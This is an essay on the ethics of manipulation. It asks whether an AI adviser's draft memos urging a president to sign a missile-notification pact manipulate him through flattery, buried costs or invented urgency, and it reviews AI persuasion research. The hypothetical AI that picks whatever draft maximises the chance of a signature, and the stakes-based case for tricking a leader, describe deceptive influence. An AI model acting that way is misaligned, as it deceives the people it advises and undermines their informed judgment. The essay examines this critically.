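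Self-interest can be evidence of how people will behave. If A gets credit whenever he gives notice, B has more reason to expect him to keep doing so. Praise can also be evidence when it comes from someone who knows the subject. If naval experts who had studied B's ships praised the agreement, their knowledge would give A reason to worry less, but his enjoyment of the praise would not.

So the AI can mention credit when it describes what signing would bring A, but it shouldn't use credit to make a doubtful factual claim easier to accept. These uses are hard to separate, because once A has read that an agreement will make him famous, he may hope the risks are small and read about them less critically. In Draft 2, the AI could discuss the risks first, ask A how serious he thinks they are, and only then mention the credit. Draft 5 does the reverse by claiming that B is about to sign. A would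 care a great deal about this because of their rivalry, and he may act on the claim before asking whether it is true.

### The accounts applied to the drafts

In this table, "yes" means the draft is manipulative. In every case, the AI is A's adviser and thinks the agreement is good, and A's renown is a real but minor reason for him to sign.

| Account | Draft 1: public prize | Draft 2: accurate credit, full merits | Draft 3: rivalry first, costs in annex | Draft 4: insincere praise | Draft 5: invented urgency |
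|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden influence** | No: A can read the clause | No: the credit is stated openly | Yes: A can't easily learn why the costs are in the annex | Yes, unless A recognises it as flattery | Yes: A can't easily tell that the claim has no basis |
| **Concealed intent** | No: the clause makes its purpose plain | No: the AI plainly wants him to sign | Yes: the AI can pass the annex off as normal layout | Yes: the praise passes as an honest opinion | Yes: the claim passes as news |
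| **Trickery** | No: the prize is real and A knows the terms | No, unless the AI means the credit to crowd out the merits | Yes: it draws A's attention away from relevant costs | Yes: the AI wants A to believe something it has no grounds for | Yes, if trickery includes claims made without regard for truth |
| **Failure to track reasons** | No: the prize adds a real reason | No, unless the AI plans for A to sign because he overrates credit | Yes: it keeps A from weighing the costs | Yes: being praised is no reason to sign | Yes: A responds to a reason that may not exist |
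| **Inducing a mistake** | No: A can judge the prize correctly | No, if the AI helps A judge the credit correctly | Yes: A overlooks costs, and may act on a resentment he has resolved to ignore | Yes: A misjudges himself or his adviser's opinion of him | Yes: A hurries because of an unfounded belief |

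## The view that manipulation uses the leader's weaknesses as levers

People can manipulate someone without hiding anything or saying anything false. In an example of Gorin's that Klenk retells, two colleagues, Adams and Wilson, are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, so Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He doesn't hide his reason for doing this. During a stressful period she gives in, and her work suffers.

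Adams seems to have found a weakness in Wilson and used it. Several philosophers base their accounts of manipulation on that idea, or on the attitude of someone who would do this. On these accounts, a memo that contains only true statements can still manipulate A.

### Weakness and pressure

Joel Rudinow, who devised the malingerer example, defined manipulation in 1978 as influencing people by deception or by "playing upon a supposed weakness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first listed pressure as a separate method, then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness he expects will keep the target from resisting. The weakness only has to be "supposed", so if the file is wrong and A feels nothing about B, the first page of Draft 3 will probably fail, but the AI will still have tried to manipulate him.

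Draft 3 plays on A's resentment and his habit of skipping annexes. Draft 4 plays on his craving for esteem, and Draft 5 combines deception with an appeal to the rivalry. Drafts 1 and 2 are harder to judge because they also rely on his wish for renown, which may not be a weakness.

Other writers focus on pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it and could refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They count such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver think influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to show people that an act fits their own assessment of the outcomes. Instead, he presses on what he takes to be the "manipulable features" of their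 motivation.

Pressure explains nagging and sulking well but fits the five drafts less well. Draft 5 hurries A, and Draft 3 makes him dread coming second, but neither threatens him with anyone's displeasure. Kligman and Culver also say that coercion involves incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Read literally, that would make a large enough prize in Draft 1 coercive, since giving notice would be A's best choice whatever B did, though most people would call the prize a generous offer. According to the encyclopedia, most of these writers claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

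### Motives A may not know about

Eric Cave distinguishes conscious concerns from motives that people have without being aware of them. He uses the term "motive manipulation" for influencing someone by engaging these unconscious motives. In one of his examples, a man who has grudgingly agreed to see a play makes his companion miss the opening by triggering her buried compulsion to go back and check the stove.

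A surely knows that he likes being famous. He may not know that he resents B, and may think his hostility is a sober view of her country. If so, the first page of Draft 3 appeals to a motive that he doesn't recognise in himself, and Cave's account applies. If A admits that he resents her, the account doesn't apply, although the page is the same. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way, so Draft 3 could still be manipulative for another reason.

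This makes the account hard for an adviser to use, because a file is more likely to record what A resents than whether he is aware of the resentment. The AI could avoid this problem by naming the motive. If it told A that he might enjoy signing before B does, and that this was a poor reason to sign, he could decide for himself how much the enjoyment should count.

### Too much readiness to influence

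In a 2003 paper, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense. It concerns how much someone tries to influence others, by what means and for what ends. The opposite vice is influencing others too little, as when someone withholds useful advice or lets a drunken guest drive home. An AI that refused to mention the credit A would likely get, for fear of tempting him, might be making this mistake.

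Baron's account explains why trickery and pressure seem to belong together, since the same person is often willing to use both. It is less useful for identifying manipulation. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who keeps offering a woman rational arguments about a decision she has every right to make alone, after she has asked him to stop. He is trying too hard to influence her, but he isn't manipulating her. An AI that sent A a sixth accurate memo after he had said no would have the same fault.

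### Not caring whether A sees the reasons

Klenk also looks at the influencer's state of mind, but his criterion is more specific than excess. On his view, a manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. The manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons.

Klenk first called this carelessness, then negligence, and settled on indifference because manipulators often plan with great care. They are indifferent only to whether the target sees the reasons. *Interpersonal Manipulation* compares them to bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, who may say something true, but not because it is true. Similarly, a manipulator may give a good argument because it happens to work.

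For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act on their reasons because they recognise them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as can arguments, so a vivid account of the 1995 rocket scare would qualify.

An influencer can avoid manipulating someone without caring about that person's goals. In Klenk's example, a marketer puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. She may not care what happens to the people who walk past, but she isn't manipulating them. B's foreign ministry could also write to A purely for B's sake without manipulating him, provided it chose its arguments because they showed him his own reasons. Caring about the outcome is not enough to avoid manipulation. An adviser who is sure that the agreement is good for A, but picks whatever wording will get him to sign, is manipulating him.

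### Choosing the draft most likely to work

An AI could write hundreds of versions of the proposal, estimate from the file how likely A was to sign each one, and send the version with the highest estimate. It would then be choosing the draft d that maximises

P(A signs | d, file).

This AI cares about truth and reasons only if they change the probability of success. Suppose it gives Draft 3 a 60 percent chance of success and Draft 2 a 45 percent chance. It sends Draft 3, and as long as A wasn't going to read the annex, it would do so whether the costs listed there were trivial or ruinous.

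Now suppose that, according to the file, A reads every annex and dislikes advisers who bring up B. The estimates might change to 30 percent for Draft 3 and 55 percent for Draft 2, so the AI sends Draft 2. A receives an honest memo that covers the merits and drawbacks in full, but the AI did not choose it for its honesty. Klenk's view implies that the AI is manipulating A here too. An adviser who sent Draft 2 because it set out A's reasons would not be manipulating A.

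*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) extends the view to future AI applications that optimise for influencing their users effectively. Their influence would count as manipulation if the function of the means they used was not to reveal reasons.

Klenk's test needs some care when only good arguments work. Imagine that A is as logical as Mr Spock, Klenk's own example, and that only written proofs can move him. An AI that cared only about getting his signature would send him proofs. If a proof had failed to show him his reasons, the AI would have sent something else, so it seems to pass the test. Klenk wants to say that even Spock can be manipulated, and he adds a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, but a proof meets that condition too.

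The definition in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) handles the case better. Under it, influence towards a goal is manipulation when the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons. The AI's influence on Spock meets this definition, because it sent him proofs only to get his signature.

The AI could satisfy Klenk by discarding every draft that obscured a drawback or made a claim without evidence, then sending the one A was most likely to understand. It would be riskier to send the remaining draft he was most likely to accept. If the AI had only a few drafts to choose from, this might be no worse than a teacher picking the livelier of two accurate explanations. But if it had thousands, it might pick the one whose wording best discouraged A from thinking about B's ships, even though that draft mentioned them on the first page.

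Critics could object that Klenk's account covers far too much, since sellers rarely care whether buyers see their reasons. He accepts that much commerce is manipulative in his sense, but he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. Lovers manipulate each other harmlessly, and parents often get small children to do things without explaining why. For Klenk, manipulation is wrong where the norms of the setting call for persuasion. Those norms plainly apply when an adviser writes a private memo to a president about missiles, but much less when B proposes a toast.

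### Manipulation by degrees

Klenk thinks an act either is manipulative or isn't, and that only its wrongness depends on the setting, but Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation itself comes in degrees. His *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are usually too entangled to separate. As an influence gradually changes, he says, people eventually start to see it as manipulation, as one person operating another like a machine.

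Cohen calls manipulation a cluster concept. It has ten typical features, none of them necessary, and the more of them an influence has, the closer it is to a standard case. The table scores the drafts on seven of the features, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. Cohen assigns no numbers, so the scores are only a rough illustration. They apply to a case where the AI is A's adviser and wants the agreement for the sake of A's country.

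| Feature | Draft 1: public prize | Draft 2: accurate credit, full merits | Draft 3: rivalry first, costs in annex | Draft 4: insincere praise | Draft 5: invented urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intention to work A like a machine** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Getting into his head** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Exploiting a psychological vulnerability** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Bypassing or subverting rational control** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
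| **Lack of transparency** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Unwanted effect on A** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Influence nobody would expect in the setting** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total out of 14** | 3 | 2 | 13 | 11 | 13 |

Draft 1 gets a point for treating A like a machine because the draft's designer expects a reward to produce a response. It gets another for novelty because few agreements include prizes for presidents. Draft 4 scores lower than Draft 3 partly because leaders are used to flattery from their staff. Drafts 3 and 5 get the same score, although inventing a story about B seems more dishonest than burying an accurate annex. Adding up points can't settle such comparisons, and Cohen relies on perception to judge how the features combine.

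The other three features don't distinguish the drafts. How strongly the influencer intends the influence could be the same in all five. Whether he acts for his own sake and whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan depend on who commissioned the memo. If B's navy wanted the agreement mainly to learn where to send its ships, even Draft 2 could gain four points.

A high score doesn't by itself make a draft wrong. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also thinks it does a lot of good as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when argument would fail or backfire. By his definition, a host who quietly puts a nervous guest at ease is manipulating her. One objection, found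 in the encyclopedia, is that people who call something manipulation usually mean to criticise it, so a definition this broad misses part of the word's ordinary meaning.

In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen (2025) extends his defence to politics, including negotiation and government. He argues that citizens and leaders sometimes lack the motivation to take in political information, and that manipulation can overcome this and make rational persuasion possible. This is the best argument for putting A's renown near the top of a memo, because the leader is easily bored and a line about credit might get him to read the paragraph about B's ships. The defence doesn't cover Draft 3, because that draft uses his interest in B to get his signature before he reaches the costs.

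### Is ambition a weakness?

A defender of incentive-framing could say that ambition is a normal motive, not a weakness. They could add that if appealing to a normal motive were manipulation, telling a hungry friend about a good restaurant would be manipulation too.

Rudinow's defenders can answer that a normal motive may still be a weakness in a particular person. Many people enjoy a drink, but Wilson's desire for one is a weakness because it can defeat her own judgment about what to do, and Adams is counting on that. By the same standard, A's ambition is a weakness if it would lead him to sign an agreement he would otherwise recognize as bad. An adviser who praises him until he stops asking questions is relying on ambition to defeat his judgment, but an adviser can mention the credit he would get without doing so by keeping the costs in view.

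This answer seems right, but it makes Rudinow's account depend on the ones that define manipulation by damage to reasoning, because he now has to tell a weakness from an ordinary motive by asking whether it distorts A's judgment. His account still draws attention to how a manipulator chooses his target. A weakness need not be a character flaw. Skipping annexes is a sensible habit for a busy president with honest staff, but it becomes a vulnerability when someone on the staff decides to exploit it.

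The objection doesn't affect Klenk, because he only has to ask why the AI mentioned ambition, not whether ambition is a weakness. In the table, removing the vulnerability points from Drafts 1 and 2 would lower scores that are already low, but Draft 3 would keep its points for exploiting A's resentment and reading habits.

### Does a bad motive spoil a good memo?

Suppose two AIs send A identical copies of Draft 2. The first chose it because it sets out his reasons, and the second because it had the highest predicted chance of success. A thinks about the memo equally well either way, so it seems odd to say that only the second AI manipulates him. Perhaps the second AI is a worse adviser that happened to send a good memo.

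Klenk (2022) offers a partial answer in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, which separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He concedes that the indifference account reveals "next to nothing about the manipulatee". He proposes a different test for the target, whose behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. Klenk adds that Othello's complaint would be much the same if Iago were a cyborg.

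It's less clear that A is wronged when he reads an honest Draft 2. The AI's indifference changed nothing on the page, and he signed after weighing the real costs and benefits. He might still object that he was entitled to advice chosen to inform him, and that he got informative advice only by luck. On balance, the second AI seems to have acted manipulatively but not to have manipulated him this time.

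Its attitude still matters to A because he will rely on it again. If he stopped reading annexes, the first AI would keep telling him the costs, while the second would start hiding them as soon as that raised its estimate. If A found out how the second AI had picked its memo, he would have no reason to withdraw his signature but good reason to read the next annex.

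## Whether leaders are owed the same protection as others

Philosophers mostly test their accounts of manipulation on patients, parents, voters and colleagues, but A is a president with missiles. If somebody flatters him into a treaty, few people will feel as sorry for him as for Wilson, the recovering alcoholic whose rival kept offering her drinks. Some would say he has less right to complain. Others think it is worse to trick a president than a private citizen, because millions of people have to live with what he signs. This section assumes the adviser is a person, to keep the question about A.

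### Why a president might have less to complain about

Much of the worry about manipulation is that powerful people will use it on weaker ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Marxist accounts of how ideology helps capital exploit workers, and feminist accounts of gaslighting, which leads women to doubt their own judgment. An adviser who plays on A's vanity has less power than he does. A can ignore her memo, sack her, or ask his generals for a second opinion. He also chose a job in which people constantly want things from him.

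A's staff protect him less than this suggests. The politicians whom Sheffer and colleagues tested were at least as prone to framing effects as ordinary citizens, and A's experts can't correct a memo that he never shows them. If his own adviser uses the memo to trick him, he also loses the person he would rely on to spot the trick.

Some people also have no other way to influence the powerful. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women who could not pursue their ends openly. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that prisoners who manipulate may be fighting back in a small way against a system that took away their freedom. A junior official whose honest memos never get past A's chief of staff could offer a similar excuse. But that excuse covers only people who can't get a hearing. It doesn't cover B's foreign ministry, which has an ambassador,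 or A's defence minister, who presumably sees A every week.

Anyone can use the size of the stakes as an excuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pact would cut the yearly chance of an accidental war from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and that such a war would kill a million people. The pact would then save an average of 500 lives a year. If Draft 3 has a 60 percent chance of success and Draft 2 has a 45 percent chance, as assumed earlier, sending Draft 3 instead of Draft 2 would save an average of 75 more lives a year. A's interest in not having his resentment exploited looks small by comparison.

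The calculation leaves out the risk that A discovers the trick and withdraws. If that risk is 1 in 4, Draft 3 produces a lasting agreement only 45 percent of the time, which is no better than Draft 2. The chance of war is also a guess, and an adviser who is attached to her own treaty will probably overestimate it. Still, if the figures were sound and discovery was unlikely, the argument would be hard to dismiss.

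### The interrogator and the bomber

In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator named Irving could trick a terrorist named Tonya into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he must let the bomb go off. Under the two milder views, he may trick her, though for different reasons.

On the pro tanto view, the lives saved outweigh the wrong of tricking her. On the presumptive view, a situation like this one can cancel the presumption, so there is no wrong to outweigh. If Irving could learn the location just as quickly by honest means, the pro tanto view would give him a moral reason to use them, but the presumptive view would give him none if the presumption had been cancelled. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She thinks some manipulation isn't wrong at all, and that other considerations can outweigh the wrong of the rest.

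Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, draws the same distinction, between exceptions and exemptions. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save many lives has an exception. The promise still counts, so she may owe the other person an apology. Police who lock up a hostage taker have an exemption, because he forfeited his right to walk free by taking hostages, and nobody owes him an apology. Parmer thinks a negotiator who tricks the man into surrendering also has an exemption.

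Unlike the bomber, A's president has done nothing to forfeit his protection against being tricked. Refusing to sign may be a mistake, but a president is entitled to refuse a treaty that worries his generals. High stakes could therefore give the adviser an exception at most. She would still have a reason to try Draft 2 first, and she would owe him an apology if she tricked him. A president who was secretly preparing to attack B would be much more like the bomber.

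Cohen denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong, so he would say that the adviser needs no exception. He could still object to her deception in Draft 5.

### Dirty hands

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) asks what remains of a wrong once it is justified. In one of his cases, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser. In another, a newly elected leader who has campaigned against torture arrives in a colonial capital where rebels have planted bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours. He orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where the bombs are.

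Walzer thinks that both men may be doing the right thing, but that both are guilty of breaking rules that still apply to them. A good politician will know he is guilty: "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". Utilitarians can reply that guilt is merely a feeling, useful because it stops people from breaking good rules too readily. Walzer answers that anyone who really believed this would stop feeling guilty, so the feeling would no longer be useful. He also denies that a good outcome clears the wrongdoer.

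Walzer lists manipulating people among the things that a candidate with clean hands won't do. His view therefore allows that an adviser might be right to send Draft 3 and still wrong A by sending it, even if the pact later prevented a war. She should tell A what she did as soon as it is safe, and accept the consequences. Walzer was drawn to a play by Albert Camus whose assassins accept execution for their killings, and he compared a milder version of their attitude to civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly and take the punishment. But he thought nobody was in a position to punish a politician who breaks moral rules for reasons of state. The adviser's case is easier because A can punish her by sacking her.

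According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later came to think that leaders may override deep moral constraints only in conditions approaching catastrophe. This is a far stricter test than his earlier one, which a deal with a ward boss to win an election could pass. A missile pact in a quiet year would probably pass the earlier test and fail the later one. The later test seems better suited to the case of tricking A, since without a crisis there is time to write him another honest memo.

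### A decision made for other people

So far only A has had a complaint. But he signs on behalf of his country, and an appeal to his private gain can corrupt the decision without deceiving him, just as a president who takes a bribe usually knows what he is getting.

Peter Bratsis quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye's definition of corruption as behaviour that departs from the formal duties of a public role for private gains in money or status. Status matters here because A craves it. Under this definition, he can enjoy the applause for a good treaty without being corrupt, since signing one doesn't depart from his duties. Forbidding that enjoyment would be hopeless anyway. Walzer says of the politician that "he cannot serve us without serving himself", because success brings power and glory.

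In *Two Concepts of Corruption*, Thompson distinguishes individual from institutional corruption. In individual corruption, an official receives a benefit that does not serve the institution, and provides a service in return under circumstances that reveal a trade. Institutional corruption is harder to see. The benefit is useful to the institution's work, but the institution systematically does favours for whoever provides it, in ways that tend to weaken the procedures that keep the institution to its purpose.

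*Mediated Corruption* (1993) examines the Keating Five, American senators who pressed regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a banker who had raised money for their campaigns. Thompson argues that this kind of corruption requires neither a corrupt motive nor an improper benefit. Politicians need campaign money and are supposed to help constituents, but combining the two can still damage the democratic process.

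Fame could do similar damage in A's office. Popularity helps a president get things done, so it is useful to the institution as well as to him. But suppose ten good proposals and ten bad ones reach him in a year, and each good one he signs benefits the country by 1 while each bad one harms it by 2. If A looks mainly at the merits, he signs six good ones and one bad one, for a total of 4. If his advisers learn to open every proposal with an accurate forecast of the public credit he would get, he might sign eight good ones and five bad ones, for a total of −2, even though nobody has lied to him or paid him.

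The result depends on how closely the credit a leader gets matches the merit of his decisions. If the press reliably exposed bad agreements, accurate forecasts would put A off them. Where it doesn't, an adviser can't defend her appeal to his fame just by saying that this treaty is good, because she is also helping to train him to judge proposals by the fame they bring him. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, recommends looking for other ways to serve the function that the corruption serves. In A's office, that function is getting a bored president to look at dull but important proposals, and setting aside a fixed hour for them each week might achieve the same thing.

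### A bribe, a medal and a forecast

Paying A personally to sign would be a bribe. Suppose B's foreign ministry instead privately promises him B's highest decoration. B still controls the benefit and A still gets it only by signing, so the secret promise looks a lot like a bribe for someone who values medals more than money.

An open promise of the medal is less bad, because A's voters can ask what he did to earn it. The prize in Draft 1 is better still, because it rewards giving notice, which the public needs, while the medal only rewards signing.

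The adviser in Draft 2 who tells A that signing will probably bring him credit is telling him how the people he answers to are likely to react, which an elected leader is supposed to care about. She isn't offering him anything, because the credit would come from reporters and voters and she can't give or withhold it. Unlike a bribe, which A would keep even if the agreement turned out badly, credit can be lost. That makes lasting credit a more respectable thing to forecast than a good week of headlines, which A would get before anyone knew whether the agreement worked.

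Predicting that a leader will get credit for signing becomes an offer if the person making the prediction controls that credit. A newspaper owner who tells A that signing will get him good coverage is making a promise, and probably a threat as well.

### Whose right does the trick infringe?

The philosopher Sophie Gibert would ask about rights instead of how to define manipulation. In a 2023 paper she defends what she calls the Reductive View, that manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving further reasons, in a way that infringes one of that person's other rights. In a passage that Soziopolis reproduces, she says she means rights against interference, and that these are not themselves rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

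Gibert supports the view with examples of manipulation that she considers harmless. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. A negotiator plays on his counterpart's ego. She thinks none of these acts is wrong in any respect. But she thinks it would be wrong for the negotiator to dredge up sensitive information about his counterpart to make him too ashamed to bargain well.

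The source of the file on A therefore matters. If it came from A's speeches, Gibert might see nothing wrong in a foreign negotiator using it to flatter him. If it came from his medical records or the confidences of his friends, using it could infringe his privacy. On her view, Draft 5 is wrong if A has a right not to be misled, and Draft 3 may be too. She relies on that right in a case where Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is short, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him.

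Parmer thinks Gibert brings in a right against being misled because her argument needs one, and he doubts that any theory of rights could forbid misleading people while allowing others to manipulate them. People constantly complain about manipulation itself, he argues, and Gibert would have to explain why they are all mistaken. He also thinks her harmless cases prove little. Writers on negotiation already dispute whether bargainers may use such tactics. Even if they may, that could be because negotiators have accepted a practice that suspends their usual claims, as boxers do when they enter the ring.

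Perhaps A accepted such a practice by going into politics, but he could give up only his own claims. A boxer who agrees to take punches can't agree on behalf of the people in the front row. Likewise, A can't give up his citizens' claim to a president who uses his office for them.

Gibert's formula doesn't cover this claim, because it mentions only the rights of the person whose reasoning is influenced. It would have to be extended to the people on whose behalf that person decides, which seems reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that her view will look ad hoc unless we already have reason to believe in the rights it uses. The right to faithful service easily meets that condition, since oaths of office and laws against bribery rest on it. A would be the one who broke the duty, but the adviser would have helped him, much as someone who offers a bribe shares the blame with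 the official who takes it.

It's less clear what faithful service requires. Suppose a leader signs a good treaty mainly because he wants to be famous. His citizens have got what they needed, though not for the reason they would have liked. Trust law usually makes trustees hand over unauthorised profits even if the trust lost nothing, but few people would apply the same rule to credit for a treaty. But if his adviser hid the costs, so that the leader never weighed them, the citizens have a complaint even if the treaty is good, because he was supposed to check it for them.

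The other worry in the encyclopedia is that some clearly wrongful manipulation may infringe no independent right. Massimo Renzo, one of Gibert's critics, thinks the manipulation itself is the wrong. On his account, a manipulator takes over people's ability to respond to reasons and makes it serve her own ends, even when she wants what is best for them, because she is still imposing that end on them. A would then have a complaint about Draft 3 even if it infringed no other right and the treaty worked out well for everybody. Renzo's account fits how people usually react when they learn they have been manipulated, but it doesn't explain the citizens' complaint, so it needs to be combined with something like the right to faithful service.

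### Two pacts

The notification pact described so far is good for both publics. A second pact might have A and B promise to notify each other only of tests that they have already announced to airlines and shipping. Neither side would learn anything new, but the two presidents would get a grand signing and a joint institute named after them, funded by taxpayers. This pact might even do harm, because newspapers would report that the danger was over and nobody would press for a real agreement.

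The case for laxer standards does not apply to this second pact. No lives depend on it, so nothing outweighs the wrong of tricking A, however powerful he is or however weak the person tricking him.

For Draft 2, an honest memo about the second pact would tell A that the pact adds nothing to his country's security, that the institute will cost money, and that he will probably enjoy the coverage. If A reads the memo, understands it and signs, the memo isn't clearly manipulative under any of the accounts of manipulation, since it hides nothing from him and doesn't mislead him. But being candid with A is not enough, because he is spending public money on his own fame, and an adviser who recommends signing helps him do it.

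With the first pact, Draft 2 is fine on both counts. A knows what he is signing, the citizens get a safer country, and the credit rewards him for serving them. Draft 3 fails on both counts, though a real emergency might excuse it. It treats A as an obstacle and withholds the information about B's ships from the one person whose job is to weigh it for everyone else.

Leaders' power therefore changes who can complain about how they are treated more than it lowers the standard for how they should be treated. They may have to tolerate toasts, bluster and one-sided letters from foreign ministries that would be unkind to aim at a private citizen, but they have no authority to accept tricks that harm their citizens.

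### The facts that would settle a case

The most important fact is whether the proposal would pass on its merits alone. This can mean that a well-informed person who cared only about the public would sign it, or that A himself would sign it if there were nothing in it for him. If the well-informed person would refuse, as with the second pact, nobody should appeal to A's fame. If both would sign, the adviser can mention the credit but doesn't need to. The hard cases are good proposals that A would turn down without a personal benefit.

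Advisers nearly always think their own proposals are good, so the adviser's opinion is weak evidence that hers is. She could cross out every line about A and give the rest to someone with no stake in it, preferably someone who knows about ships. If experts disagree, the proposal may still be good, but A needs to hear about that disagreement more than about the headlines.

Whether anyone has tried open persuasion also matters, because on the pro tanto view there is always a reason to prefer it. An honest memo that the chief of staff threw away doesn't count as an attempt. The adviser also still has honest options if she could change the terms. For example, if A's generals worry about B's ships, the two sides could notify each other of a larger launch area, which would reveal less about where to send ships. If war really is close, she should be able to say what has changed since last week.

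A refusal is also easy to misread. The writer Sarah Skwire, discussing a book on manipulative marketing, accused its authors of being too quick to suspect manipulation whenever poorer people made choices the authors wouldn't have. An adviser can make a similar mistake about A by assuming that only vanity or spite could explain his refusal. If he never opened Draft 2, she can fairly say that he hasn't considered the pact. If he read it, talked to his generals and decided the ships were too great a risk, then he considered her open argument and disagreed. Sending him Draft 3 after that would be a way of overruling him.

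## What changes when the adviser is an AI

People have put up with flattery and slanted memos from human advisers for centuries. A has spent his career among such advisers and knows roughly what a minister wants and when an envoy is overdoing the praise. He has had much less practice with AI. Whether he should tolerate the same conduct from an AI depends partly on how AI systems already behave around leaders and how persuasive they are. The evidence on both is more limited than the publicity suggests.

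### What exists and what companies advertise

The CIA's chatbot is the clearest case of a government simulating foreign leaders. In the Star, Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised it as cheap and quick to build but gave no figures for how well the virtual leaders predict the real ones. The agency says the chatbot is meant to help it understand leaders, which is a more limited use than writing appeals to them.

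A CIA team has also run war games in which language models play some of the parts. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team based characters on historical foreign leaders, using details of their politics and leadership style from sites such as Wikipedia. Both the characters and the choice of model could change the course of a game. One small model kept drifting towards diplomacy even when its character called for something else. An official who rehearsed against a simulated B could therefore mistake the model's bias towards diplomacy for B's readiness to talk. The team's first full game had six human players, too few to measure much.

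Other work leaves personality out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave language models 333 peace agreements and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine, then asked for draft settlements. Its *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes three results. In the most ambitious, Russia and Ukraine promised to defend each other. Neither set of documents resembled the file on A. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Slunkin (2025) urges the State Department to build a secure system that includes negotiation modelling, though such a system may not exist yet.

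Anadyr Horizon, a New York firm, sells a platform called North Star and has added Red Horizon, which models how the decisions of governments, militaries and markets could grow into crises. The Defense Post's *Anadyr Horizon Simulates How Decisions Trigger Geopolitical Crises With Red Horizon* reports the launch but no test of a forecast against what a leader later did.

Among files built for influence, the closest known equivalent to A's comes from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* is an archive on how the company harvests data, builds profiles and spreads propaganda with AI. The documents mention profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, according to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), and The Record describes messages aimed at "the weak spots of individual minds". But GoLaxy's active campaigns seem to have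 stayed in the Indo-Pacific, and the company denied giving technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Nobody has shown that a message based on such a profile changed a politician's vote.

In 2026 the congresswoman Kat Cammack claimed that China had "digital twins" of every member of Congress. She gave no evidence, as Garely concedes in *Has China cloned your congressman?*, but he points out that American researchers had already used members' tweets to build models that predicted their votes. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) similarly simulated the votes of European legislators, and its results fit earlier findings that these legislators answer mainly to their national parties. A simulation may therefore predict a politician's votes well without any information about his vanity.

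Ordinary office use is probably the most likely way for an AI to influence A. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members of Congress and their staff use chatbots to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. A memo on missile notification could easily reach A through an aide who asked a chatbot for something the president would like.

### Information and personal data

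The main experiments on AI persuasion tested members of the public. None of the participants was a head of government or had generals to consult, so the results apply to leaders only by analogy.

An early study, *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), suggested that personal data would matter a good deal. Sandra Matz and colleagues found, with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored messages.

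In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing a political issue with one of 19 language models. In some versions the model knew the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in others the researchers had also trained it on details such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in agreement on average, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Instructing the model to provide information had a much larger effect, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

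The models instructed to be informative were the most persuasive because they made more claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A memo without flattery can therefore still mislead A, because it contains more claims than his staff have time to check.

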